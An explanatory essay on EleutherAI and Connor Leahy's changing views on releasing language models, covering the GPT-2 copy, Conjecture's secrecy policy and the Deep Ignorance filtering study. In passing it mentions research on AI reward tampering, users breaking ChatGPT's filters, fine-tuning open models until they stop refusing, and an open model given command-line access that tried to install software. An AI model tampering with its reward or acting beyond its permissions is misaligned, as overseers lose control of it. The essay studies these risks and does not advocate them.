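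New models from other groups gave the people who remained a good reason not to resume building larger ones, but the timing suggests that the group had stopped for another reason. Leahy and Black had already set larger models aside by April 2022, three months before BigScience released BLOOM, its model with 176 billion parameters. The departures probably ended EleutherAI's effort to build larger models.

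The departures had a more obvious effect on alignment research. EleutherAI admits that it could do little beyond interpretability because so many of its alignment researchers were at Conjecture and OpenAI. It started some other work in late 2022, including a project that used an open-source game engine to study whether an AI system would tamper with its own reward signal, but most of the effort went into interpretability.

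The institute continued to reproduce models that companies kept to themselves. Google had described Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in June 2022 but never let mathematicians use it. EleutherAI and several academic partners set out to reproduce it and released their first mathematical models in October 2023.

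## How has Leahy's position on releasing models changed?

Leahy has said since mid-2019 that developers should publish some models and hold others back, but his default has changed. In 2019 he meant to release a model unless someone talked him out of it. By 2022 his company kept risky findings secret unless everyone involved agreed to share them. He now campaigns to stop anyone from building the most powerful systems.

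### The copy of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse. That June, Leahy, then a student in Munich, said he had trained a copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to." He had already posted his training code and two smaller models. In a companion essay, he defended the plan and asked readers to change his mind.

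Three people from OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour without persuading him to hold back the model, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, did persuade him. Leahy explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, six days after he had set out his plan. He still stood by most of his arguments for release, but he had decided that GPT-2 itself was not what mattered. He thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern.

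Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because it was a poor copy of OpenAI's. In an *Addendum*, he compared the two by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On one standard test OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. A LessWrong commenter suspected that this failure had made a principled refusal more appealing to Leahy, as a way to salvage some importance. Leahy said the failure had instead tempted him to publish the model and apologise, because there was so little left to fear, and that he held it back mostly as a symbol of good faith.

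In *OpenGPT-2*, two master's students published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They argued that many other people could do the same, since they had done it with no experience of language models. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019), and Leahy put his own version on GitHub on 13 November. He had been deferring to OpenAI's caution, so releasing his model after OpenAI released its own was hardly a change of mind.

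### The 2021 case for release

Early in EleutherAI's history, Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing machine-made text would get cheaper to produce "whether we release a model or not," and that the group could mainly influence who got to study it. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, published in June 2021 and attributed to Leahy by InfoQ (2021), gave the full argument.

Leahy argued that safety researchers needed the weights of large models because some abilities appear only at scale. GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to learn from before more dangerous ones arrived.

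Researchers did use the models. Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, worked with GPT-Neo. A group that included David Bau found where a language model stores particular facts and edited them, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The group showed that the method worked on GPT-J, but ran its main experiments on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released itself. The anonymous critics of 2023 also pointed out that EleutherAI could have given vetted researchers access to a model before releasing it to everyone. The need for research is a good reason to give researchers the weights, but Leahy needed a further argument for giving them to the public.

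Leahy argued that anyone really dangerous could get such a model anyway. He estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99% of GPT-3's damage when it published the paper, because the paper showed that a known design would keep improving if a developer spent more money on it. He wrote that if volunteers with donated hardware could build a large model, "then just about anyone can," and he listed six others that companies and institutes had already built.

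*Publication decisions for large language models* offers a partial test of Leahy's claim that rich companies gain little from other people's openness, although it estimates the effect of publishing training code, not weights. It estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's code beforehand, Meta would have finished its own 175-billion-parameter model about two weeks sooner, with a 90% range of one to six weeks. EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a range of one to six months. These estimates support Leahy's claim, but small groups gain more, so a public release mostly affects what they can do.

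EleutherAI was also a poor example of "just about anyone." Leahy told the Open Source Initiative in 2022 that when the group started, only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to build these models, all of them at large corporations. Even with free hardware, EleutherAI never built a model as large as GPT-3.

Leahy also thought the additional danger from everyone else was slight. He guessed that the worst 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and they could train their own models. He thought society would have to get used to machine-written text, as it had got used to Photoshop. For models as weak as GPT-J, this has held up fairly well. But both of his 99% figures are guesses, and the argument covers only what people might do with the models. It leaves out the subject of most later criticism, which was that a release might speed up AI development by inspiring new companies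 or giving other laboratories useful data and code.

Leahy did say that EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it somehow had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is nearly 6,000 times GPT-3's parameter count, so the example gave no guidance on any model the group was likely to build.

### Secret by default

Conjecture started from the opposite default. On 29 July 2022 it posted the *Internal Infohazard Policy* its staff followed. The policy covers only infohazards that could speed up AI development, such as a faster way to train neural networks. Conjecture also wanted staff to hide its interest in such a technique, even one that someone else had already published.

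The reasoning was that trust does not scale. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it is only 4%. Conjecture therefore divided information into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's infohazard coordinator must agree |
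| Private | Particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and the company assumes it cannot take the information back |

Conjecture staff were to make a new technical project secret if it could conceivably lead to more capable AI. Anyone could ask for a project to be made secret, and Leahy, as coordinator, had to justify any refusal. He could stop a team from telling another person a secret, but the written rules did not let him share one on his own. A reader who helped run another organisation warned that requiring unanimous agreement and outside consultation could make a decision take months instead of days.

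Leahy also decided whether a leak had been intentional, and anyone who leaked intentionally would be dismissed. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide. In 2023, the critics hesitated to rely on the policy because they thought that Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn the whole policy.

### Was it a reversal?

Those critics noted that Leahy had planned a release in 2019, delayed it, argued for release in 2021, and then adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company. They found his 2021 arguments plausible, but complained that someone who had changed his stance this often might do so again, particularly under commercial pressure.

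Leahy has denied that his position changed deeply. After he had stopped running EleutherAI, he wrote in a comment on another author's post that the group had never believed in releasing everything. He said it had published specific models for specific reasons and had released nothing that would "push the capabilities frontier," the level of the most capable existing AI systems.

This is mostly right. He had stated the exception for dangerous models in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B was well behind the best private models. In a mid-2022 interview, he also said that EleutherAI had kept at least two discoveries quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the results. EleutherAI published the idea later. Leahy believed he had shown a draft to the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, but there is little evidence beyond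 Leahy's word for how early the group had the idea.

Conjecture's leaders gave a narrower defence in their 2023 reply to the critics, saying that the costs and benefits of releasing "small open source models (pre-Chinchilla)" were a matter for nuanced judgement. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, showed that developers had been training models on too little text and that a smaller model trained on more could beat a much larger one. A low parameter count therefore became a less reliable sign that a model was weak. EleutherAI had released all its models from the founders' time before Chinchilla, so the defence covers them, but it would not automatically cover a model of the same size today.

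EleutherAI's training software is harder to reconcile with Conjecture's later policy on infohazards. GPT-J used a new software library, and InfoQ reported a 125% improvement in training efficiency over GPT-Neo. The first example of an infohazard in Conjecture's policy is code that trains networks faster. Leahy could reply that the large laboratories already had code at least as good, but that argument is weak under a policy that hides even an interest in published techniques. Under Conjecture's rules, EleutherAI would probably have kept the library to itself. Leahy kept the same principle at Conjecture but applied it far more strictly.

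### Release and superintelligence

Leahy's clearest public doubts about EleutherAI seem to date from 2022. In the mid-2022 interview, he said releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake," though he did not think it was one. He told the Open Source Initiative that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea." In the same conversation, he compared language models of that size to electricity, which he was glad nobody had banned, and said nuclear weapons were different. These remarks do not amount to regret, and he does not seem to have disowned the releases since.

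By June 2023 he was describing open models as part of the danger. On Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he said that hobbyists around the world were running such systems on their own hardware, so "there will be no shut-off button." He was most worried about programs like AutoGPT, which runs a language model in a loop so it can set itself tasks, use tools and act on the results. He said he had been concerned about this for years but had mostly kept quiet. He also recalled that, long before ChatGPT, someone on his Discord server had connected an open model to their own computer's command line, and it was trying to install software. Given the date, the model may well have been one of EleutherAI's.

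He still did not trust the companies. That November, on Eye on A.I. (2023), he discussed the risks of open models but also the danger of leaving such a powerful technology in the hands of a few.

By then his main objection was to building superintelligence at all, whether or not the weights were published. In their 2023 reply, Conjecture's leaders urged a ban on developing it, even by companies that guarded the weights. They also said that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, though OpenAI had never published that model's weights. Leahy has since campaigned for a ban at ControlAI. But a ban on superintelligence would not settle what to do with weaker models, and someone could support it and still agree with most of what Leahy wrote in 2021.

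### Did the releases do more good than harm?

The 2023 critics thought that EleutherAI had mostly failed at safety and had sped up AI development. They found that the group itself had produced little meaningful alignment research in Leahy's time, though they acknowledged that GPT-J had been useful to others. Their main criticism was that EleutherAI had been pivotal in creating Stability AI, which recruited much of its first team from the EleutherAI server. Stability published most of its models, which the critics thought would make a future pause on AI development harder to enforce. But they also wrote that Stability had not made many algorithmic advances, and that its founder might have found engineers elsewhere.

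A commenter who had interviewed Leahy for three hours tried to put numbers on all this. His unit was the harm that OpenAI did by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so an effect of −1 is as bad as that paper. He gave each effect a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value:

| Effect of EleutherAI | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile, which other laboratories used | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
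| Interesting researchers in larger models | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Future open models built with its software | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in existing AI systems | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
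| Creating a place where the two groups could talk | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |

He added up the lower ends to get −1 and the upper ends to get 3.275, and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good." The midpoint of that range is about 1.14.

As he admitted, probabilities do not add up this way. All eight effects would have to turn out badly at once for the total to reach −1. If they are independent and each follows a bell curve, the 80% range for the total shrinks to roughly 0.3 to 2. But they are probably not independent, and some may overlap. Creating a place to talk about alignment was presumably one way EleutherAI interested people in it, and removing that row lowers the midpoint to 0.56. The list also omits Stability AI. If it was as harmful as the GPT-3 paper, including it would subtract another 1, bringing the total to −0.44 and reversing the verdict.

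The GPT-J row, which is more informative than the total, has a slightly negative midpoint, even though the commenter was sympathetic and counted the model's use in safety research. All the clearly positive entries in his table come from EleutherAI's influence on people, whereas Leahy's 2021 argument was mainly about research on the models.

### The case for staying open

EleutherAI still defends openness. In her statement to the Senate forum, Biderman argued that keeping a model behind a company's interface only hides its dangers. She said that commercial safety filters were much better at making models look safe than at making them safe, and that companies regularly suspended researchers who tested their limits. When the training data is open too, an outsider can check whether a model's output is made up or repeated from that data. Like Leahy, EleutherAI describes the technology as potentially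 dangerous, but it objects to leaving decisions about it to "the employees of a handful of companies."

Like her, Leahy has little faith in the filters. On Clearer Thinking, he cited how quickly Twitter users broke ChatGPT's filters as a sign that nobody knew how to control these systems. But weak safeguards are an even bigger problem for open models, because anyone with the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

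*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, is EleutherAI's most direct answer to this problem. Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to keep it from learning the material at all. They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats, then used a second, small model to select which flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and compared them.

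The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological threats, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or lets the model search for it, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. Their questions measure the ability to make a weapon only indirectly, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specific knowledge, so it would do little about Leahy's worry in 2023 that someone would set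 an open model to work on a goal and nobody could turn it off.
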